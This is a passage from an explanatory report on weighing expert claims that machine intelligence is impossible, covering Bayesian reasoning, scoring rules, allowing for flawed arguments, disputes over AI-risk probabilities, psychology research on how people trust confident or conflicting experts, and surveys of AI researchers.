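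The layperson therefore still faces experts who contradict each other, but she can now ask them whether the Ingenia Theorem applies to human behaviour in particular. This is a narrower question than whether machine intelligence is feasible, and a complexity theorist with no opinion about AI could answer it. She can also follow some of the replies herself. If the proof also shows that computers cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, she needs no mathematics to see that it must contain a mistake. But she has to trust a specialist that the proof would show that.

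## How should a flat "impossible" be weighed against a probability?

Two specialists can know the same things and reason in almost the same way, yet one may say that machine intelligence is impossible while the other gives it a 10% chance this century. Someone who wants to defer to an expert may give "impossible" more weight because it leaves no room for doubt.

Suppose two complexity theorists read a new argument that nobody can build machine intelligence. Both follow every step and find no mistake, and both remember other arguments that looked just as good until someone found a flaw. The first reports the argument's conclusion and says "impossible". The second allows for the chance that they have both missed something and says "10%". They agree about the argument and differ only in whether their answers account for their own fallibility.

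### What could prove each claim wrong

The table shows what a listener would learn about five claims if machine intelligence arrived in 2060, or if it had not arrived by the end of 2100.

| Claim | It arrives in 2060 | It has not arrived by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | False | Undecided, since it may come later |
| It is possible in principle | True | Undecided, since nobody may have found the way |
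| It is inevitable | Undecided, since things can happen without having to | Undecided, since it may come later |
| It will arrive by 2100 | True | False |
| It has a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 | Undecided | Undecided |

One working machine would refute the claim that machine intelligence is impossible, but, as with perpetual motion, only a proof could confirm it, however long we wait. A scientist who says "never" in 2026 could therefore die in 2070 without being corrected, even if she was wrong.

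Each year without machine intelligence is some evidence that it is impossible. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that machine intelligence is feasible at all, and 60% likely to arrive by 2100 if it is. If 2100 passes without it, she should use Bayes' theorem to lower her 50% to about 29%. That is closer to "impossible" but still short of it, and another century of failure would lower her estimate further.

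A single outcome cannot refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If machine intelligence arrives, an expert who gave it 10% can point out that events with that probability happen one time in ten. The outcome still counts for or against her relative to another expert. If a rival had given it 60%, its arrival was six times as probable on his figure as on hers, so a listener who had trusted them equally should now favour him by 6 to 1. Checking her calibration, which means whether about 10% of the things she calls 10% likely happen, takes many forecasts, and an expert on machine intelligence will give listeners at most one outcome to check.

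### Cromwell's rule

In 1650 Oliver Cromwell wrote to the leaders of the Church of Scotland, who were backing his enemy, and begged them to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The British statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that evidence could bear on. The reason is in Bayes' theorem. Let F be the claim that machine intelligence is feasible and E some new evidence:

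P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) ÷ P(E)

If P(F) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 too, whatever the evidence. The table shows how much people with different starting probabilities should change their estimates after ten, and then twenty, independent pieces of evidence. Each piece is twice as likely if machine intelligence is feasible as if it isn't.

| Starting probability | After ten pieces | After twenty pieces |
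|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 99.999% |
| 1% | 91% | 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 51% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under Bayes' theorem, enough evidence will persuade even a sceptic who starts at a probability of one in a million, but no evidence can raise a probability of 0. If someone who started at 0 watched a machine do every job in the economy, she couldn't use the theorem to update, because she had given that observation a probability of 0 and would have to divide by it. In practice she would change her mind, which suggests that her probability was never really 0.

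Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, goes further than Cromwell's rule in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008). He compares certainty to infinity. People can count upwards indefinitely without reaching a number called infinity, and he thinks they can collect evidence indefinitely without reaching certainty. This is hard to see in percentages, because 99.99% looks almost as close to 100% as 99.999% does. He therefore prefers log odds, measured in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds). On that scale 50% is at 0, 99.99% at 40 and 99.999% at 50. The distance between two points is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other, and both 0% and 100% are infinitely far away.

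Yudkowsky admits that under his proposal, mathematicians would have to derive many theorems again without assuming that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to exactly 1.

Logical truths are a more serious difficulty. Standard probability theory gives them a probability of 1, and most people would say they are certain that 53 is prime. If nobody may be certain of any mathematics, nobody may be certain of Bayes' theorem, and then it is unclear how to revise one's confidence in it. The objection is a good one for the statements themselves, but a statement can be a logical truth even if nobody is sure that it is. Checking that 53 is prime takes three or four divisions, whereas a proof about machine learning may fill dozens of pages and depend on whether its symbols stand for the right things.

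A reader can accept the objection without assigning machine intelligence a probability of 0. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion depends on a premise about what mathematicians can model. That premise isn't a truth of logic, so the uncontroversial form of Cromwell's rule applies to it.

### How much should a wrong 0% cost?

Forecasting researchers grade probabilities with scoring rules, formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Two common ones are the logarithmic rule, with penalty −ln p, and the Brier rule, with penalty (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

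| Forecast | Logarithmic penalty if the event occurs | If it doesn't | Brier penalty if the event occurs | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 0% | Infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they really believe. The rules differ in how much they penalize misreporting near 0% and 100%. If an expert privately thinks the chance is 1% but announces 0%, her expected penalty rises only from 0.0099 to 0.01 under the Brier rule, but from 0.056 to infinity under the logarithmic rule.

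In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens permanently ruins her logarithmic score, however well she predicts everything else. They say this is why the forecasting website Metaculus adopted logarithmic scoring. They also think this scoring rule encourages forecasters who are unsure of a small probability to report the high end of their range. More exactly, a forecaster who can't decide between several probabilities does best to report their average. If she is equally torn between 1% and one in a million, the average is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and about 5,000 times the lower one.

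Which rule is fairer to the expert who says "impossible" depends on what listeners do with her opinion. If they treat it as one opinion among several, her mistake has a limited cost, and a limited penalty seems right. If they stop looking for evidence because she has said that there is nothing to find, they can't recover from her mistake, and the logarithmic penalty describes their position better. (Some ways of pooling, or combining, several experts' probabilities also let a single 0% cancel everyone else's figure.)

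### Allowing for a flawed argument

A scoring rule can only grade an expert after the event. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how to adjust an extreme claim in advance. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. To get the probability that a reader should use, one has to add the case in which it isn't:

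P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

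The problem is worst when the stated probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody's reasoning is reliable to one part in 10⁴⁰, so the figure mostly shows how confident a physicist can be on the assumption that his reasoning is correct.

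"Impossible" is the limiting case, in which P(X | A) is 0. Suppose an argument that machine intelligence is impossible is 90% likely to be sound, and that without the argument one would give machine intelligence a 40% chance. Then:

P(feasible) = 0 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

A reader who is 90% convinced by an impossibility proof should therefore still give machine intelligence a 4% chance. The more cautious of the two complexity theorists would reach her 10% if she thought the argument was 75% likely to be sound.

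The 90% figure may not be fair. Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often scientific work is wrong. One statistical estimate was that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying. These figures come from established fields with agreed methods, and arguments that combine philosophy, neuroscience and the mathematics of complex systems probably fail more often.

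Ord and colleagues suggest assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations separately, then multiplying the chances that each is good enough. In Landgrebe and Smith's case, the theory is their account of complex systems. The model treats the mind as such a system and assumes that engineers would have to emulate it. The steps from premises to conclusion take the place of calculations. Even a reader who is 95% confident in the theory, 95% confident in the model and finds nothing wrong with the steps gives the argument only a 90% chance of being sound. If Rapaport persuades her that a machine might not need to emulate the brain, she may lower her confidence in the model to 50%. The argument's chance of being sound then falls to 47.5%, and her estimate of the chance that machine intelligence is feasible rises from 4% to 21%.

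Both numbers in this calculation depend on the case, so a crank's claim can still get a very low probability even though any argument against it could be flawed. Physicists have tested conservation of energy for well over a century, so the argument against perpetual motion is far more than 90% likely to be sound. Even if it were flawed, a particular inventor's machine would almost certainly not work. This method is a better guide than Clarke's first law because it bases how far to trust an "impossible" on the record of the argument behind it, while Clarke's law depends only on who is speaking and what he says.

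A second impossibility argument can also reduce the remaining doubt. If two arguments are each 90% likely to be sound and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%, and the 4% becomes 0.4%. But independence is a strong assumption. For example, neither Landgrebe and Smith's argument nor the Ingenia Theorem would rule out a machine that did every job without imitating a human mind.

The same formula also lowers claims of certainty. Suppose someone argues that machine intelligence is inevitable, and we think the argument is 90% likely to be sound. If it is unsound, the chance of machine intelligence is again 40%, so the total is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.4), or 94%. The table applies these two assumptions to a range of expert opinions.

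| What the expert's argument implies | After allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| Impossible (0%) | 4% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 49% |
| Inevitable (100%) | 94% |

After the allowance, "impossible" and "1%" are hardly different, so a listener has little reason to give the first much more weight. The table applies only to experts who have not made an allowance themselves. Someone who says 10% may already have included doubts about her argument, as the second complexity theorist did, and a listener who corrected her figure again would count the same doubt twice.

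"Inevitable" also needs more support than "feasible" does, since it implies that no war, shortage or political decision will stop people from building machine intelligence. The Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues made a similar claim about population in 1960, when they fitted a curve to the world's population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* reports that researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the model was at fault, because it assumed that growth would keep accelerating, but the growth rate peaked within the decade.

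### What experts mean by "impossible"

So far this section has taken "impossible" to mean a probability of exactly 0. Speakers often use it more loosely, as a child does when she calls her homework impossible. Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, found out how badly such words can mislead people, and described the experience in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

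In 1951 Kent's office reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had read the phrase as meaning something much less likely. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the report what odds they had in mind. They had all agreed on the wording, but their odds ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

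Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certainly not" means about 7%, give or take 5 points, and "impossibility" means 0%. He listed "virtually impossible" and "almost impossible" among the synonyms for "almost certainly not". So an expert who shortens "almost impossible" to "impossible" lowers her stated probability from about 7% to 0%, and people often drop the "almost" in conversation.

Careful speakers sometimes state a result separately from their confidence in it. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reports that Hans Bethe had calculated that this was "almost certainly impossible". The phrase fits Ord and colleagues' formula, with "impossible" as the result of the calculation and "almost certainly" as the degree of trust in it.

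It is harder to tell what Landgrebe and Smith mean by "impossible", because Smith's remark about a future revolution in mathematics suggests "very unlikely", while their comparison with the halting problem implies literal impossibility. A listener can ask for odds. Someone whose probability is 0 should be happy to take £1 now in return for promising £1 million if machine intelligence ever arrives. Most people would refuse, but that doesn't prove they have doubts, since they may dislike gambling or expect an argument about whether the machine counts.

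### The case against numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that asking experts for percentages instead of vague words can do more harm than good. They object to estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which governments might use to justify restricting AI. They see only three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic, and argue that none of them works.

The first way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can predict a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of similar species that built superintelligent machines. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, but neither is much help in judging whether people could lose control of an AI. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line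 through deaths caused by AI so far would probably predict a tiny risk, but it would describe today's technology, not the future systems people are worried about.

The second is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and physicists can estimate the damage. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable theory of those. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Geoffrey Hinton seems to agree. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

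If the numbers are guesses, we would expect them to differ, and they do. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to 0 to see on the graph of the results.

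Narayanan and Kapoor also show why track records can't settle who is right about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The second can therefore overestimate rare events by a factor of thousands. But the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point, so it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

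People can misunderstand one another even when they use numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure was about a thousand times lower.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to using a single number in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He gives the example of someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, based on the faces she has seen. But only one face definitely has a star, and up to four could have one. Lohn would report these two figures separately. He calls the strength of the evidence in favour Belief (1/6 here) and what remains after subtracting the evidence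 against it Plausibility (4/6), and he uses the gap between them to measure ignorance.

Applied to machine intelligence, Belief and Plausibility can distinguish between experts who all say "10%". One may have weighed the evidence fully and found a tenth of it in favour and nine-tenths against, so her Belief and Plausibility are both 10%. Another may think that 90% of what she would need to know is missing, and that the remaining 10% splits into 1% for and 9% against, so her Belief is 1% and her Plausibility 91%. The second expert should react far more strongly to new evidence, but a listener who hears only "10%" can't tell the two apart. Lohn admits that these quantities also put numbers on the unknowable, and that the various rules for combining them can give strange results.

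Some experts refuse to give a number. In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that far too little is known to make an estimate. Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, had told Swedish television in September that the risk was low but that nobody could rule it out, according to Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*. On Kent's evidence, readers could take his answer to mean almost any probability below 50%.

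People decline for different reasons. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down an AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions took the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. The Swedish researchers' objection was instead about the state of knowledge.

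These objections are persuasive about extinction but apply less strongly to machine intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because milestones come up often enough for forecasters to build a record, and HLMI is a milestone. But HLMI is much further from anything yet achieved than the usual benchmark is, so a record on benchmarks only weakly supports a forecast of HLMI. The objections also don't support an expert who says "impossible". If there are no past cases and no adequate theory, she has no better basis for 0% than others have for 10%, and 0% is the more precise claim. Someone who takes the objections seriously should say that she doesn't know.

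### Deciding without a number

Defenders of numerical probabilities reply that people who refuse to state them use them anyway. Imagine that the civil servant from the beginning of this report can spend £10 million on a plan for the arrival of machine intelligence, and that the plan would save £500 million if it arrived. Spending the money is worthwhile, on average, if

probability of arrival × £500 million > £10 million

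which means a probability above 2%. If she doesn't spend it, she is acting as though the probability were below 2%, whatever she says about the impossibility of estimating it. An adviser who tells her "impossible" has told her not to spend. If she works out that this adviser's argument leaves a 4% chance, the expected saving is £20 million and she should.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are all anyone has when a choice can't be avoided, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to cite. The paper also considers the objection that this reasoning would let a tiny chance of a huge disaster dictate every decision. It replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and a probability of four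 per cent isn't tiny either.

Theorems support this reply. As Holden Karnofsky explains in *The Bayesian Mindset*, people whose choices don't fit any set of probabilities and values will make decisions that are inconsistent or self-defeating in some way. People can avoid this without writing probabilities down, as long as they act as if they had them. The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to one-off events, such as a landing on Mars before 2050, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. They accept that private individuals may bet on their hunches, but they object to a government restricting people's freedom based on a probability it can't justify to them.

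The reply is correct, but it establishes less than it may seem to. The civil servant's choice shows only whether her estimate is above or below 2%, so she never needs to decide between 4% and 10%. The mathematician Timothy Gowers needed to know even less about the risk when he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he describes himself as "far too uncertain" to argue for any position on the risk. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower it by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That calculation requires a guess about how much the work would lower the risk, but no estimate of the risk itself.

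Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The civil servant can easily follow this advice if the estimates range from 5% to 50%, because all of them are above the 2% threshold that justifies the plan. If they range from 0.5% to 20%, some are below the threshold, and she will have to look for better evidence or a cheaper plan.

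## How do people respond when experts disagree or sound certain?

The civil servant may never do this arithmetic. If one adviser tells her "impossible" and another says "somewhere between 1% and 10%", she may find the first more convincing. Psychologists have studied how people react to advice like this, but mostly when it is about stocks, car accidents and sport. Experiments that show people conflicting or uncertain statements by AI experts are hard to find, so applying most of these findings to machine intelligence means assuming that people react to AI experts in the same way.

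### Sounding sure

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme figures. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and two of the experiments showed that his confidence affected how much they thought he knew. Psychologists call this use of confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

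Overconfidence is hard to spot in a list of probabilities. Suppose two advisers expect the same ten stocks to rise, one giving each a 70% chance and the other 95%, and seven of them do. The first adviser was perfectly calibrated, and the second was overconfident. But anyone who only counts correct predictions will give both advisers seven out of ten, and the second sounded more certain. A scoring rule would distinguish between them, but few people apply one in their heads.

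People notice an outright mistake more easily. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) describes two experiments with college students. In the second, 103 students judged a confident witness and a hesitant one who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible, the British Psychological Society reports.

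Both reactions are reasonable. If a listener knows nothing else about two witnesses, the more confident one is probably more likely to be right. Once a witness has been confident and wrong, her confidence is weaker evidence that she is right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found the same pattern in two further experiments with opposing witnesses. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People took confidence as a sign of accuracy until they saw how well a witness's confidence matched her accuracy.

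Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested whether people dislike uncertainty itself. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a game, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between advisers, most chose the one whose advice included some uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was the word "probably", which people disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

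Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later gave some participants an adviser's forecast alone and others the forecast with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value. In all but one of the studies that compared the two, people followed the forecast at least slightly more often when it came with a range.

These results make sense together if people distinguish doubt about the adviser from doubt about the event. An adviser who firmly says "70%" seems to know how unpredictable the game is, while one who says "I'm not sure" seems to know little about it. Price and Stone's well-calibrated adviser fits this explanation less well, because he also gave numbers, yet people preferred the other adviser. The reason may be that people were comparing different things. Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions, and people know that nobody can be certain about a game.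 Price and Stone's advisers both gave probabilities, and 95% doesn't seem less reasonable than 70% until someone has checked many forecasts.

If the same holds for machine intelligence, an expert who says "30% by 2050" won't necessarily lose her audience to one who says "never", although she might if she began with "I'm not sure". A recent episode supports this. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post that drew enormous attention to the odds of catastrophe that AI researchers give one another, such as 10% or 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the result as an online panic. The public didn't dismiss these experts for being uncertain, though a 10% chance of extinction would alarm people whoever said it.

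A layperson who listens to both sides can tell, without any technical knowledge, that confidence is a poor guide in this dispute. Landgrebe and Smith are sure that machine intelligence is impossible, and Musk is sure that something beyond it has already arrived. They can't both be right, so at least one side is wrong despite being certain.

### When nobody exposes the mistake

The participants in the witness experiment changed their minds because the researchers told them about an error. If an expert says machine intelligence will never arrive, nobody can show that the prediction is wrong until it does.

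Narrower forecasts about AI can fail quickly. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR, which runs the benchmark, added a new model on 8 May, before the survey closed, so the experts began to get feedback on that forecast within three weeks. LeCun's prediction that superior intelligence won't appear within three years runs until September 2029.

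The confident witness lost credibility over an error that had nothing to do with the accident. By the same reasoning, people who remember that Musk expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2025 can reasonably discount his certainty about other dates. But people often have to remember such errors themselves, whereas in the experiment the researchers pointed out the error to participants. Outside the laboratory, an expert who makes only sweeping claims benefits from sounding sure and is unlikely to be proved wrong, while one who publishes forecasts with specific dates will sometimes be publicly mistaken.

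### Deciding who counts as an expert

People also judge expertise by what the expert concludes. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) studied this using climate change, nuclear waste disposal and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The sample was 1,500 US adults, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*. The researchers described fictional scientists with degrees and posts from leading universities, randomly varied whether each one called the risk high or low, and asked participants whether he was an expert.

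Participants judged a climate scientist with the same credentials differently depending on whether his conclusion suited their values. People who favoured equality and community were much more likely to call him an expert when he said the risk was high, while people who favoured individualism and traditional authority were much more likely to do so when he said it was low. Kahan and his colleagues use the term "cultural cognition" for this tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit one's values. It helps explain how two groups who both want to follow the scientists can each believe that most scientists agree with them.

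Judging experts by their conclusions is sometimes reasonable. If a man with a chemistry degree says that water contains no oxygen, his listeners should think less of his chemistry, because they have good evidence that water does contain oxygen. But a preference for equality or tradition is not evidence about whether buried nuclear waste will leak, so people who use it to judge experts on that question are making a mistake.

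Even someone with a well-founded opinion can go wrong when weighing what experts say. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that machine intelligence is feasible, then finds ten researchers with similar credentials, five on each side. She decides that three of the five doubters can't be real experts. The remaining seven favor her view five to two, so she becomes 90% sure. But she created that majority by excluding the three doubters, so it gives her no reason to be more confident.

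Cultural cognition may be weaker for AI because it depends on social groups having taken opposite sides. A national survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue in the United States, although trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. Most Americans therefore have no party position by which to judge AI experts. They may still judge experts by other beliefs, such as whether a mind is more than a brain, but this is a guess.

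Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, which reports on Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of thousands of people between 2023 and 2025. The main reason was concern that AI scientists' research has dangerous unintended consequences. That concern is a good reason to want them supervised but a weak reason to doubt their forecasts, since researchers who are reckless about consequences may still know what they are about to build.

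### How laypeople explain the disagreement

Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked Americans from an online panel what causes scientific disputes. In their first study, 605 people each read about one real dispute, over dark matter, marijuana or the future rise in sea level, and rated 30 possible causes from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"). In the second study, 373 people read about dietary salt or nanotechnology. The answers fell into three groups, which the table shows with their average ratings.

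| Dispute | Competence and methods | Interests and values | Complexity and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| Marijuana | 3.46 | 3.28 | 3.22 |
| Dark matter | 3.43 | 3.09 | 3.45 |
| Salt | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.28 |
| Nanotechnology | 3.39 | 3.32 | 3.40 |

Every average lies between "sometimes" and "often", so people did not settle on a single explanation. Some of the small differences make sense. For example, participants blamed interests least in the dispute over dark matter, where it is hard to see who would profit from either answer.

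Other results suggest less careful judgment about why experts disagree. People who gave one kind of cause a high rating tended to rate the others highly too, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.68 in the first study. For nanotechnology, people who distrusted science thought all three kinds more likely. These ratings can be consistent, since several causes can operate at once, but someone who rates every cause as likely out of distrust has not identified why these particular scientists disagree.

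Familiarity with the subject also seemed to matter. Personal characteristics such as trust in science, knowledge and belief in conspiracies accounted for 19% to 29% of the variation in ratings for nanotechnology, but only 6% to 14% for salt, which everyone eats. If that pattern holds more widely, general attitudes probably shape opinions about AI disputes too, because few people know much about the technology. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy to choose the correct description of how language models work from three options. Only 24% of the control group did so, compared with the 33% or so expected from random guessing.

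Dieckmann and Johnson also describe German research in which people blamed motives more when one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university. Many disputes about machine intelligence fit this pattern, so people are likely to explain them by bias. That explanation is reasonable to consider, though both sides in these disputes have something to gain.

The list of 30 causes didn't include scientists meaning different things by the same words, even though such differences explain much of the quarrel between Musk and LeCun. The ratings therefore can't show how often people would think of this cause on their own. Experts may also disagree because they don't know one another's work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. However,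 short readings on the subject barely changed their views, so either unfamiliarity was not the main cause or a short reading is not enough to overcome it.

### Forecasts and arguments about AI

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. When the researchers combined the three forecast groups, they found that reading a forecast raised concern about technological unemployment. It did not change which policies people supported, and earlier dates generally caused no more concern than later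 ones.

Oddly, people were no more worried by a forecast for 2026, two years away, than by one for 2060, when many of them will have retired. If they believed both forecasts, they were wrong to ignore the date, but they may not have believed the early one. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. The researchers suggest that this date may have seemed more credible, though they did not test that explanation. If it is right, these participants did not simply believe the boldest claim, and their doubts about 2026 were sensible.

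An expert's number can also reassure people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test of arguments that AI is risky, one of which was that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. A reader who commented on the results guessed that estimates of the risk had gone down because people tend to state a higher figure than they believe. A simpler explanation may be that someone who had thought the risk was 20%, and who trusts experts, should lower her estimate on hearing that they say 5%.

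Battiston and colleagues tested conflicting messages more systematically, though they attributed them to fictitious politicians instead of experts. In late 2024 they randomly assigned 11,418 people to read an optimistic statement about AI and automation, a pessimistic one, a balanced one or nothing. The balanced statement said that the future was uncertain and combined the good and bad effects described in the other two. Compared with reading nothing, the pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, about twice the average of the other two effects. It also raised the share who mentioned job losses by 5.5 points, which was much closer to the corresponding average of 4.6.

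Among people who read both sides, those who began with a favourable view of the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those with an unfavourable view responded more to the optimistic one. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Kahan's results. It is reasonable to change one's mind more in response to a less familiar argument, and doing so may be easier while the political parties have yet to take sides on AI.

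Experience with the subject may also matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, before and after they heard the case that AI could cause human extinction. Newcomers to the subject tended to raise their estimates of the risk, while the self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. The experts may have known objections that the newcomers had never heard, or they may have been defending opinions they already held. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it covered a single event and had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

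## How many AI researchers say machine intelligence will never be built?

Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody will ever build machine intelligence. To count the experts on each side, a novice needs to know how many AI researchers agree with them. In surveys that offered "never" as an answer, the share of respondents who chose it ranged from 1% to 41%. The surveys covered different groups of people and different achievements, and in one, a person could choose "never" while thinking that machine intelligence would probably come.

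### Michie's poll of 1972

The earliest known survey on the subject doesn't seem to have offered "never" as an answer. Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published some of its results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), though it is unclear whether he ran the survey, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. In one question, they estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human, apparently choosing from 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years.

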